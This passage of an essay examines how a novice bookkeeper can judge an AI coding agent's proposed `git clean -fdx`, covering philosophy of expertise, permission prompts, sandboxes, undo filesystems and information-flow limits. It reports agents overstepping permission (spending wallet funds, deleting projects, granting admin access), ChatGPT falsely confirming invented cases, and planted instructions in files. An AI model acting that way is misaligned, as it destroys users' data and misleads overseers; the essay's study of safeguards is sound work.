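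The result applies only indirectly to a person using an agent. Everyone in Huang's simulation gathers evidence, whereas the bookkeeper has none about how to repair the program. The bookkeeper's trust also doesn't change what the agent proposes next, so they have no feedback loop like the one in the simulation. The simulation better describes the programmers and reviewers whose opinions the bookkeeper might read. If an agent does well by chance in its first week and later reviewers defer to the early ones, its reputation may depend a lot on luck. A reviewer who has tested the agent independently for months deserves more weight.

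### Experts with something to gain

Huang's scientists all report their beliefs honestly. In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Alexander Guerrero considers experts who may have a reason not to. In what he calls "strategic expertise contexts", both sides know that one of them is the expert, and the expert's interests differ enough from the listener's to justify some doubt. His examples include mechanics, lawyers and manufacturers.

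Philosophers who write about testimony often start from ordinary speakers, such as a stranger giving directions. The stranger has no obvious reason to mislead anyone, so it seems reasonable to believe them unless something looks wrong. Guerrero argues that this default does not apply in strategic expertise contexts, where experts may have reason to mislead, and that the listener should first investigate the source. Even a listener who hears the truth may not gain knowledge, because they could easily have met a less honest expert and believed a falsehood.

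Other people's interests can affect what an agent proposes, even though the agent earns no commission. Its maker may gain if it looks quick and capable, and an attacker who plants instructions in a file gains if the agent follows them. The bookkeeper usually cannot rule out either influence, so Guerrero's caution seems appropriate.

He separates four questions a listener might ask: whether someone is an expert, whether they are more expert than a rival, whether they are sincere, and whether this particular statement is likely to be true. An agent's score on a programming test helps answer the first two. It does not show whether planted text has influenced the agent today, and a highly capable agent can still be wrong about what one folder contains.

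Guerrero puts less weight than Goldman on disclosures of interest, since customers already know that a mechanic wants to sell repairs. He also warns that some professional rating schemes give an "excellent" rating to nearly everyone, or to everyone who pays. He has more faith in a record that ordinary people can check. If ten friends have used the same mechanic for years, always got the best price and never had a problem return, that should give a newcomer "some confidence" in the mechanic's skill and sincerity. Levy's brake-pad example raises a fair objection, because the ten friends may all have paid for unnecessary work. But the friends compared prices with other garages, which makes a long-running swindle less likely.

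It may be easier to give experts a stake in the outcome than to detect their motives. Guerrero tells the story of officials who oversaw China Southern Airlines' preparations for the year-2000 computer bug and were on a flight as the new year began. That could reassure a passenger who didn't understand the software. An AI company could give itself a stake by promising to pay for files its agent wrongly destroys. Such a promise would be worth less for leaked passwords, because a customer could seldom trace the leak to the agent.

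### What a novice can do without settling the dispute

Levy's argument is about lasting disputes, and many of the bookkeeper's questions are not in dispute. For example, programmers agree on what the x in `git clean -fdx` does. Levy himself remarks that disputes tend to end where a record is easy to understand. His argument has more force on the more contested question of whether an agent is safe enough to work unsupervised on someone's accounts.

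He also concedes in a footnote that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than finding one, because the novice can build on whatever the experts agree about. Suppose two programmers disagree about whether leftover files caused the fault, but both say the command would delete everything on the ignore list. The bookkeeper can refuse the command because they agree on what it would delete, and let them work out what caused the fault.

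Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, argue that novices can sometimes notice that an expert's claims don't make sense. They are responding to Levy's earlier book, *Bad Beliefs* (2022), which makes the bolder claim that people are rational to defer to their own group's authorities even when those authorities are wrong. Simpson and Handfield imagine a cult leader who predicts the end of the world. When the date passes, the leader gives a complicated astronomical explanation and a new date. A follower who doesn't understand the astronomy can still see that the leader is making excuses. A user has similar grounds for suspicion when an agent gives a new reason for the same deletion after each objection.

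The cult example only slightly weakens the argument of Levy's 2024 paper, since he accepts there that people filter out some bad testimony. Another objection from the same critics is harder for him to answer. His remedy is to improve the information that reaches the public, which requires people who can judge which authorities are credible, often in fields where they are not experts. If nobody could do that, the remedy would fail. He could reply that the people in charge would rely on experts they already trust to identify others, but then the remedy depends on whether they started with the right experts.

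Avitabile and Demichelis (2024) suggest that laypeople also look at whether an expert helps or hinders their further inquiry. A novice can see whether an agent makes its proposal easier to check, by offering a dry run before deleting anything, or harder to check, by pressing for quick approval.

A novice may also need only to adjust their confidence modestly, without deciding who is right. Grundmann, who was not replying to Levy, treats signs of expertise as fallible evidence that later discoveries can overturn. He advises laypeople to trust science to select competent people and to follow the consensus among them, but to withdraw that trust if they learn, perhaps from journalists, that scientists have broken their own rules.

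Suppose two experts disagree and a novice has no idea which is right, so the odds are 1 to 1. If the expert without a financial stake is right in 60% of such disputes, learning who has the stake moves the odds to 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, in favor of the other expert. A second, unrelated sign of the same strength favoring the same expert multiplies the odds by 1.5 again, to 2.25 to 1, or a probability of about 69%. The novice still can't be sure who is right, but has a better chance of choosing correctly than by guessing.

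Levy could ask how the novice knows the figure is 60%. If one side has spent money on looking trustworthy, the figure may be 50% or less. The reply is therefore more convincing for car repairs, where people have long compared results, than for a new kind of software.

How much a small shift matters also depends on the decision. When a mistake would be permanent, weak evidence of danger can change the decision even though weak evidence of quality cannot. Suppose replacing the lost invoices would take the bookkeeper 100 hours, while refusing a safe command would waste one hour. Allowing the command then makes sense only if the chance of losing the invoices is below 1%. Raising the bookkeeper's confidence in the agent from 50% to 69% is far from enough to meet that threshold. But if the bookkeeper initially thinks the risk is 0.5%, and then notices a warning sign that is three times as likely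 with a harmful command as with a safe one, the risk rises to about 1.5%, which is enough to refuse.

### Who could vouch for an agent

Levy and Guerrero both recommend institutions that do some of the judging for the public. Guerrero suggests a "Database of Experts", run by a neutral body, that would list each expert's credentials, past successes and any evidence of dishonesty. Users and other experts could contest the entries. Courts and journalists could pick experts from it at random, so that nobody could choose only the ones who agreed with them.

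An equivalent for agents would need a separate entry for each version of a model, covering its safe actions as well as its failures. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) makes the related argument that even a competent and honest AI agent needs technical infrastructure around it that lets people verify information and trace its origin.

Much of what the public knows about a model comes from its maker. AI companies publish system cards, which describe a model, the tests the company ran and the results. A layperson can use one to find out whether the company tested the model for destructive actions or against planted instructions, and whether it reports any failures. Judging the tests is much harder, because a failure rate of 2% could mean that the model is careful or that the test was easy.

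Outside testers have less reason to flatter the product, though some depend on the company for access or funding. Their findings can be easy to understand, such as SWE-MISBEHAVIOR's finding that agents modified unrelated files. Outsiders have also tested Anthropic's automated check. A layperson can look up who paid for a test and which version of the agent it covered, but probably cannot tell whether the tasks resemble their own work. If two testers reach opposite conclusions, the layperson again faces Levy's problem of deciding which expert to trust without the expertise to judge.

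A government could require access that private testers lack and publish a simple result, as food inspectors do for restaurants. The United States has not gone that far. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A user who hears that the government had early access to a model therefore cannot tell what officials tested, what they found, or whether they looked at the deletion of ordinary users' files.

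The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, is public but contains promises, not test results. The text, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents, and ways to shut systems down. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the agreement is too weak.

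A layperson can easily check whether an agent's maker signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, while Google and Meta did not. The signatures show which companies journalists and campaigners can hold to a public commitment, but not whose agent is safer. The promised alerts could help a novice if companies issue them quickly and in plain language. The shutdown mechanisms would do little for the bookkeeper, because `git clean -fdx` could finish before anyone intervened.

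## The dispute over treating an AI system as an expert

Better institutions could make an agent's record easier to judge, but a good record may not be enough to justify trust. Goldman, Levy and Guerrero wrote about human experts, who usually understand their work and can lose customers or a licence for bad advice. An AI agent has no licence, and philosophers disagree about whether it understands anything. If experts deserve trust because they understand their work or are accountable for it, those reasons may not apply to the agent that proposed `git clean -fdx`.

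### Authority without expertise

The case for trusting an AI system starts from the distinction between authority and expertise. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of authority. Roughly, a source is an epistemic authority for someone on a subject if it is much better placed than that person to find the truth, it is able and prepared to help, and the person correctly believes this. Authority is therefore relative to the person, whereas an expert must know more than most people in the community. A neighbour who has used Git for a year is not an expert, but could be an authority on Git for the bookkeeper.

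Lange argues that some AI systems could qualify as experts because they outperform people at particular tasks, such as detecting disease in medical images. Users often cannot follow how these systems reach an answer, but patients cannot follow much of a doctor's reasoning either. Some philosophers hold that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons. Lange replies that AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, which counts against that requirement. This will not persuade anyone who thinks people are wrong to treat AI systems as authorities.

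In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend a similar position against Boisseau, who criticised the popular analogy between AI and human experts. They argue that the analogy only has to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also think an AI system could be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

On this view, the bookkeeper doesn't need to decide whether the agent has a mind. The agent is almost certainly more likely to be right about Git than the bookkeeper is, but that is a low standard. An agent that is right about 80% of deletions does far better than someone who can only guess, yet nobody should let it delete their only copies of anything important.

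### Understanding and accountability

In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) deny that accuracy can make an AI system an expert. Drawing on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through a person's intellectual abilities and character, they argue that AI systems lack the connection to understanding that expertise requires and do not show the necessary intellectual abilities. According to *New Publication*, a summary from IBME, a bioethics institute at the University of Zurich, AI can hold only weak authority, and only in certain contexts.

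But Ferrario and colleagues think that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking can form a hybrid with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. A programmer who uses the agent and checks its proposals might form such a hybrid. The bookkeeper could then defer to the programmer and agent together, even if the agent alone did not deserve deference. The bookkeeper is less likely to form such a hybrid because they cannot check the technical half of the work.

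*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists seven differences between how people and language models reach judgments: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition and value. It warns that plausible wording can replace the evaluation of evidence and leave people feeling that they know the answer. The grounding objection is weaker for an agent that checks a folder's contents before answering than for a chatbot that answers from memory. The difference in value is harder to dismiss, because the agent loses nothing when a user's invoices disappear.

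Someone who defends treating an AI system as an expert could reply that its lack of understanding matters only if it causes errors. An agent that doesn't understand why businesses keep invoices might call a folder of them clutter, but tests on unusual folders should reveal such mistakes. Accountability is a separate problem, because even a very accurate source may have nobody to answer for its mistakes.

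Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, distinguishes trust from reliance. A climber who relied on a rope that broke is disappointed, but not betrayed the way scientists are when a colleague they trusted fakes data. Scientists cannot check everything their colleagues do, so they have to trust them to be honest and follow accepted procedures. It is appropriate to place that trust only in someone capable of taking responsibility.

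Most instruments fit this picture because scientists can trust the people who built them, just as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers. Koskinen argues that many AI systems do not fit, because their computations are too fast and complex for any human to know everything relevant about how they reach a result. In one of Koskinen's examples, researchers designed a small, colourful patch that made image classifiers report a toaster whatever else was in the image, and it was not entirely clear why it worked. Koskinen accepts that testing can help justify relying on such a system, but argues that nobody can take full, informed responsibility for the choices it makes, including choices about which risks are acceptable. For the bookkeeper, one such choice is whether a quicker repair is worth a small chance of losing the invoices.

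Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that Koskinen's standard would rule out trust in people too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on the scan, years of training and a record of accurate diagnoses. But human minds are also opaque, so nobody can rule out other influences on the diagnosis. Developers can provide similar evidence about an AI system. For example, they can use software to estimate which features of an image affected the result, then hide those features and see whether the system performs worse.

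Koskinen had already answered an earlier version of this argument by arguing that developers may be morally or legally responsible for a tool without knowing enough to vouch for how it reaches its results. Peters thinks that developers who test, monitor and constrain a system can partly vouch for it, and that trust also comes in degrees. This seems right, since nobody expects full transparency from a doctor. But the bookkeeper cannot assess the developers' evidence the way the neuroradiologist's colleagues can inspect the plaques, and so has to take the developers' word for it.

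In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) make the stronger claim that a machine's output justifies belief or action only where people accept responsibility for it. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they treat an assertion as an act for which the speaker takes responsibility. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but does not try to grab a favourite toy and flee. The child does not grasp what the words commit a speaker to. Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot take responsibility for their words either.

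This claim seems too strong, because a smoke alarm gives people a reason to leave the house even if its maker has gone out of business. But Sparrow and Flenady also warn that people may end up responsible for claims they never made, and a permission prompt can have that effect. If the bookkeeper clicks "allow" and the invoices disappear, the log will record that a person approved the deletion, but perhaps not that the person's only evidence was the agent's claim that the command was safe.

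The bookkeeper could settle what to call the agent and still not know whether to allow the command. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* makes a similar point about testimony: present-day AI systems probably lack the intentions that the usual definitions of testimony require, but changing the definitions does little to answer the important questions. The bookkeeper still has to decide how much weight to give the agent's word against their own doubts.

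### Replacing the user's reasons or adding to them

According to a view called preemption, an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons. A patient, for example, should set aside a hunch rather than weigh it against a doctor's diagnosis. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) attributes the classical version of this view to the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who took inspiration from Joseph Raz. If the agent counts as an authority, the bookkeeper should likewise set aside a vague worry about the invoices when the agent replies that the command is safe.

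The main argument for preemption rests on track records. Suppose an agent answers 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, the user answers 60 correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 41 questions, and the agent will be right on about 38 of those. A user who always defers will get 95 right, while one who settles each disagreement by tossing a coin will average 77 or 78. Overruling the agent improves the score only if the user can identify the three or so disagreements in which the agent is wrong.

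Lange thinks the standard objections to preemption are stronger for AI. An authority can miss reasons that a layperson has, and users impressed by an AI system's record may assume that it has already considered those reasons. People can also keep deferring to a bad authority, and Lange argues that AI systems give fewer warning signs, such as hesitation. Someone who gives up their own reasons may also get none in return.

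The last two objections apply more to a medical image classifier than to a current agent, which can express doubt and explain itself at length. But its explanations may not solve the problem. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* notes that a model's written reasoning can plausibly justify an answer the model had already reached. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that visible reasoning also encourages people to see the model as a superior mind and defer to it.

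Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which the user weighs the AI system's verdict together with their own reasons. The user should normally defer to a system with a well-established advantage, but hold back in any of four situations:

| Reason to hold back | How it might apply to the bookkeeper |
|---|---|
| The question is outside the system's validated subject | The agent has a good record with code, but the question is which business records to keep |
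| The system shows bias or repeats errors | The agent has mistaken needed files for clutter before |
| A comparably reliable authority disagrees | The former colleague who wrote the program advises against the command |
| The user has reasons the system probably did not consider | The invoices are the only copies, and the agent never asked about them |

In practice this is closer to preemption than it sounds, because the user defers unless one of the exceptions applies. Some defenders of preemption also allow doubts about a source's credibility, and they could accept that the agent is an authority on Git but not on the bookkeeper's records. On either view, the bookkeeper can accept what the agent says about Git and still reject its claim that the command is "safe", because that claim also covers the records.

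### What the bookkeeper knows about the files

The agent can read the names, sizes and dates of the invoice files, but it cannot tell from them that someone has shredded the paper originals or that an auditor has asked for last year's records. The bookkeeper learns such things by doing the business's accounts, so the agent's greater skill with software is no reason to discard what the bookkeeper knows.

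A worry is evidence only if it arises more often when something is wrong. Suppose an agent calls 1,000 commands safe and is wrong about ten of them. The user has a specific worry about 50 of the commands, all of which involve files the agent has not examined, and five of the ten mistakes are among those 50. The agent's error rate is 10% for the commands the user worries about and about 0.5% for the rest. If a needless refusal wastes one hour and a lost folder wastes 100, as assumed earlier, refusing all 50 commands wastes 45 hours and saves 500.

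An anxious user might instead worry about 500 of the commands. If five of the mistakes were among those, the error rate would be 1% both for the commands that worried the user and for the rest, so the worry would not help the user spot mistakes. The track-record argument would then be right that this user would do better to ignore the worry and go by the agent's record.

The bookkeeper can therefore make a vague worry more useful by making it specific. The agent may have missed that "the invoices are in that folder and we have no other copies", whereas "something might go wrong" applies to any command. Lange suggests telling the system such facts and asking it to reassess, or personally weighing them against its conclusion.

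The bookkeeper can also use the agent's advice without fully believing it. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* points out that people can rely on experts without believing them on their authority. A bookkeeper who copies the invoices to a disconnected drive before allowing the command can rely on the agent to repair the program without having to believe that the files are safe.

### What would justify believing an agent

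In the Cambridge doctoral dissertation *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, Seger (2022) asks how a user can justify believing an AI system without becoming an expert in its subject. Seger models this on the relationship between novices and human experts. Even if a doctor's explanation of a cancer treatment were detailed enough to prove it right, the patient would probably not recognise the proof. The bookkeeper could likewise fail to recognise the proof in an agent's complete account of how Git selects files for deletion.

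*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* suggests a more modest requirement, under which a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task if its users sufficiently understand what it does and cannot do. The bookkeeper does not need to know how a language model works, but it would be more useful to know that the agent has not seen the paper records and cannot recover untracked files after deleting them.

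Two frameworks published in 2026 place more of the burden on the system. *Architecting Trust*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, requires an AI source to demonstrate competence, make its claims open to refutation and behave as an intellectually honest person would. Its test of honesty and humility is how the system behaves, regardless of what happens inside the model. To make a claim open to refutation, the system should be able to report how it reached the claim, which tools it used and what would show the claim to be wrong. For `git clean -fdx`, a useful report would state a condition the bookkeeper could check: "I have not opened the ignored folders, and this command is unsafe if they contain anything you need".

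Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, set three conditions for relying on a particular answer, and strength in one cannot make up for failure in another. The system must communicate its limits in a way users can act on, and keep doing so when they question it. In one American case, two lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT answered that they were. A bookkeeper who asks an agent "are you sure?" could get the same kind of false reassurance.

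Users must also be able to inspect and challenge the answer. Karnatak and colleagues cite an evaluation in which legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of these answers cited a real source that did not support the claim, so a lawyer who only checked that the source existed would have missed the error. Similarly, an agent might link to a real page of Git's manual that does not show this folder is safe to clean.

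The third condition is that the system must take users' own knowledge seriously. Karnatak and colleagues describe a medical test in which five models gave more complete guidance when the same question appeared to come from a doctor instead of a patient. In one example, a psychiatrist got detailed advice on reducing a drug dose safely, while a patient with the same problem got a general referral. If coding agents do the same, the bookkeeper may get less information than a programmer, despite needing it more.

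Users have to interpret even good signals, such as a system's refusal to answer. A system that answered from a collection of about 50 reports declined 40% to 70% of questions, and its users took this to mean that it was not very capable. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 reports, the system declined fewer than 10%, and users could read a refusal as a sign that the evidence was missing. Karnatak and colleagues also warn of "misinformed deference", in which people pay close attention to misleading signs of reliability. A bookkeeper who carefully reads a confident but mistaken explanation could make this error.

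The frameworks are more useful to designers than to someone facing a prompt. Karnatak and colleagues do not provide a scoring system, so the bookkeeper cannot look up whether an agent passes. Lange expects few current AI systems to qualify as authorities, and considers narrow medical imaging tools with rigorous clinical testing among the closest. A general-purpose agent does too many kinds of task for one such test to cover.

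### Reliable answers and authorised actions

Lange's account covers AI systems that inform people, not those designed to solve practical problems. The bookkeeper's agent does both. An answer is reliable if it is likely to be true, but an action based entirely on true beliefs can still go beyond what the user allowed.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks whether `git clean -fdx` would delete the invoices, and the agent correctly answers that it would. An hour later, still trying to repair the program, the agent runs the command anyway. A test of its knowledge of Git would not have predicted that. In the OpenAI incident involving a cryptocurrency wallet, the model recognised that it might not have permission to use the money, but used it despite that doubt.

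An agent can also be safer than the accuracy of its answers suggests. One that often misdiagnoses faults, but works on a copy and asks before deleting anything, may do less damage than a more accurate one that acts on its own judgment. The bookkeeper therefore needs a record of both how often the agent's statements turn out to be true and how often it does something nobody asked for.

Preemption concerns only what to believe. Even if the bookkeeper should accept everything the agent says about Git, that does not give the agent permission to delete the files. A surgeon may know far better than a patient which operation would work, but still needs the patient's consent to perform it.

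## The view that limits on the agent should replace approval of each command

A permission prompt that shows only `git clean -fdx` doesn't explain what the command will do, so the bookkeeper can't give informed consent. Engineers who work on agent safety often propose asking users to set limits on the agent instead. The bookkeeper may not know what the command does, but knows that the invoices must not be lost and that nobody outside the business should see the passwords. If software enforced those two limits, the bookkeeper would not have to judge each command.

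Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of agents misusing files, which provide part of the case for this view. In 105 of them, weaknesses in users' review of the agent's actions contributed to the misuse. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, a prompt appeared but did not show what the command would do to the user's files. A few reports fall into both groups.

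People rarely report a command that they refused in time, so these figures don't show how often approval prompts prevent harm. Existing limits have a poor record too. Zhong and colleagues counted 147 reports in which a safeguard such as a sandbox or a list of forbidden commands failed, so the user's choice of limits matters a great deal.

### Sandboxes and restricted accounts

A sandbox is a barrier, usually enforced by the operating system, that confines a program to certain files. A typical one lets an agent change files in the project folder but nothing else on the computer. In 42% of the harmful cases whose extent was clear, the damage reached beyond the project. Such a sandbox would have stopped the agent that deleted a user's home folder while trying to remove a file named with a tilde.

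Restricting the agent to the project folder would not have saved the bookkeeper's invoices, because they are inside that folder. The bookkeeper would need a tighter boundary that lets the agent read the invoices to test the monthly report but not change or delete them. The agent should not be able to open the password file, although the program may then fail to log in to the accounting service during the test.

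Sandboxes can also block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox was too strict for the task or too loose to prevent harm. When a command fails inside a sandbox, the agent's software often prompts the user for permission to run it again outside, so the user must judge the command after all. After enough of these prompts, some users turn the sandbox off.

A restricted account applies the same idea to a shared computer or an online service. The agent signs in under its own account, which can do less than the user's. If the accounting service allows it, the bookkeeper could give the agent an account that can view the ledgers but not make payments. On the office computer, `git clean -fdx` would fail when it reached the invoices if the agent's account lacked permission to change the invoice folder.

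Professional programmers seem to think about permissions in a similar way. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 98% were more willing to grant an agent read-only access than other kinds, and 81% were more willing to grant access with clear limits. These answers are self-reported, but they suggest that even people who can read commands often decide based on how much an action could affect.

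### Backups and undo

Some limits let the agent make changes but ensure that the user can reverse them. A nightly backup on a drive that the agent cannot reach would have cut the bookkeeper's loss to one day's invoices. Git is a poor substitute because it has no copies of the invoices and keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a more ambitious form of undo. It is a filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files, and all of the agent's file operations pass through it.

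YoloFS keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files. If the agent deletes the invoices, they disappear from its view of the folder, but the originals stay where they were. At the end of the session, the user sees a list of the files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes. The agent cannot accept them itself.

YoloFS also records the state of the files after each command and shows the agent what just changed. An agent that sees "invoices" among the deletions can return to the earlier state and try something else.

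Undo cannot help once an agent has read a password, so YoloFS also lets users set rules for particular files and folders. A rule applies whichever command the agent uses. The bookkeeper's rules might look like this:

| Files | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The program's code | Allow | The agent can edit it, and the edits wait for the final review |
| Invoices | Read-only | The agent can test the report, but no command can delete them |
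| Passwords | Deny | No command can read or change them |
| Files outside the project | Ask | A prompt names the file and states whether the agent wants to read or change it |

A prompt about a named file is much easier for a novice to answer than a prompt about a command. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses access.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, one command meant to tidy the layout of the code also deleted documentation. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in ten of the projects, while YoloFS preserved the original files in all 11. In eight projects, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it without being told to look for it. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal, so the files could be saved only if the user caught the problem in the final review. In one of these, a script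 copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original.

On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. Users had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 without it.

A script answered the prompts in these tests, choosing "allow" whenever it could. No people took part, so the results don't show whether a bookkeeper would read the final list carefully. After `git clean -fdx`, that list might contain thousands of files that the computer can regenerate, with the invoices somewhere among them. YoloFS also runs only on Linux, and it can't recall an email or reverse a payment.

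### Rules that forbid a class of action

The bookkeeper might prefer a simple rule that the agent must never delete anything. The easiest way to enforce it is to check the text of each command and refuse any that uses `rm`, the usual command for deleting files. But there are many ways to delete files without `rm`, such as `git clean -fdx`. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which such a filter failed because it checked a command's wording instead of its effect. In 77 reports, an agent could use an ordinary command to do something it could not do with its built-in file tools.

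An AI model can consider more than a command's wording. Anthropic has given Claude Code's automated check "hard deny" rules for actions it should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. Users can add their own rules, so the bookkeeper could forbid permanently deleting business records.

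The check would still have to recognise that `git clean -fdx` breaks that rule. Before some destructive Git commands, Anthropic's software gives the check Git's report on the state of the project. Git's standard report leaves out ignored files, so the invoices would not appear in it.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how often this kind of recognition fails. An AI model sorted 120 of the tools that agents use into classes such as deleting, sending and spending, using only the tools' names and descriptions. Yan then simulated a rule against each class. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped, and blocked 4% of the others. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate in everyday use may be lower. It could be higher if an attacker disguised a tool, which the study did not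 test.

### Limits on the flow of information

Another kind of limit depends on where information comes from and where it is going. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that labels all the data it handles. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another records who may read it. New data inherits the stricter label from its sources, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted.

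Software outside the model then applies two main rules. The agent may take an action with real consequences only if no untrusted data influenced the decision, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it. If an action breaks the relevant rule, the software blocks it or asks the user.

Suppose the agent proposes `git clean -fdx` because the notes in a downloaded component include an instruction to run it. The notes are untrusted, so the software stops the command, and nobody has to know what the x option does. But if the agent mistakes the invoices for clutter, untrusted data may not be involved, in which case the rule will let the command run. Information-flow limits therefore work much better against planted instructions than against honest mistakes. They could also stop the agent from sending the passwords to a stranger, but not from deleting them.

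These limits have made agents less useful. On AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks, earlier systems of this kind completed up to 30% fewer tasks, partly because an agent that has read one untrusted email can do little afterwards without approval. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, avoids reading untrusted material until it has to. It can also ask the user to vouch once for a document, such as an email containing a ten-item to-do list, instead of approving each action that follows from it. The best earlier system needed up to 1.9 times as many user interventions as Prudentia. That count assumes users would approve the actions in every successful task, and no real users took part.

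A novice can answer some requests to vouch for a document. The bookkeeper knows whether a to-do list came from the owner of the business, but cannot vouch for the notes in a downloaded component. Wrongly vouching for a document would also be serious, because the agent can then act on everything in it without asking again.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

Plan approval falls between fixed limits and a prompt for every command. The agent first outlines what it intends to do, and the user accepts the outline or sends it back. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to take a single action.

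The difference fits the idea that people can judge aims better than means. A plan can be written in ordinary language, and users already make most of the planning decisions in Claude Code. If the bookkeeper's agent proposed to "delete everything in the folder except the program's code", the bookkeeper would have a good chance of noticing the problem.

But the difference could also arise even if users judge plans no better than single actions. A plan covers many actions, so it gives a user more to object to. Suppose a plan contains 16 actions and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, independently of the others. The chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Users may also reject a plan just to refine it. Anthropic did not report whether the rejected plans were more dangerous than the accepted ones, and rejecting 39% of plans at random would produce the same figure.

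An agent can also follow an acceptable plan in a harmful way. "Clear out files left over from earlier runs" is a sensible step, but an agent might carry it out with `git clean -fdx`, which can also delete files the user needs. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed others too, without exceeding its permissions. Approving a plan therefore works best when the agent's access is also limited.

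### Setting limits takes expertise too

Limits save the bookkeeper from judging commands, but somebody has to set those limits correctly. On a Mac or Linux computer, whether a file can be deleted normally depends on the permissions of the folder that contains it. If the bookkeeper made every invoice read-only but not the folder, the agent could still delete them all.

This difficulty seems common among Claude Code users. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and that another 43% had rules such as one allowing anything run with Python. The company's wording leaves open whether those two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A rule allowing Python is broader than it sounds, because a Python program can delete files, send messages or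 start other programs. Anthropic considers such rules practically equivalent to allowing everything, and its automated check ignores them.

Some of these users probably understood the risk and accepted it for convenience, so the figures do not measure how many people made a mistake. Users may also turn off a good limit for convenience. One Cursor user in Zhong and colleagues' collection turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

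The user also can't safely leave the job to the agent. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control. An automated check detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

Simpler rules might help, and Yan tested some on 113 people who did not work in software. The participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven unnecessary ones, to the user. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things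 and accessing private information.

The people who set rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed everything and 54% in the group with the AI model. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only the gap between 40% and 60% was statistically reliable. People in all three groups felt about equally in control.

The main reason was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules stopped 31 excessive actions, but also 11 that the tasks required. For private information, "never" would have blocked nothing useful, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

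This is stronger evidence against having users set the limits than against limits themselves, since the "never" rules did stop the actions they covered. The participants also had to choose before they knew what would happen that day, and nothing real was at stake. Still, a bookkeeper who cautiously sets deletion to "ask" will again face a prompt about `git clean -fdx`.

It would be better for the bookkeeper to tell the employer's IT department which records the business must not lose, and for the department to make the folder that holds them read-only and test the setting. The bookkeeper would still depend on an expert, but only for a setting that the expert can check in advance. Someone who uses an agent at home usually has no IT department and depends on the product's default settings.

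### Instructions and refusals that do not bind

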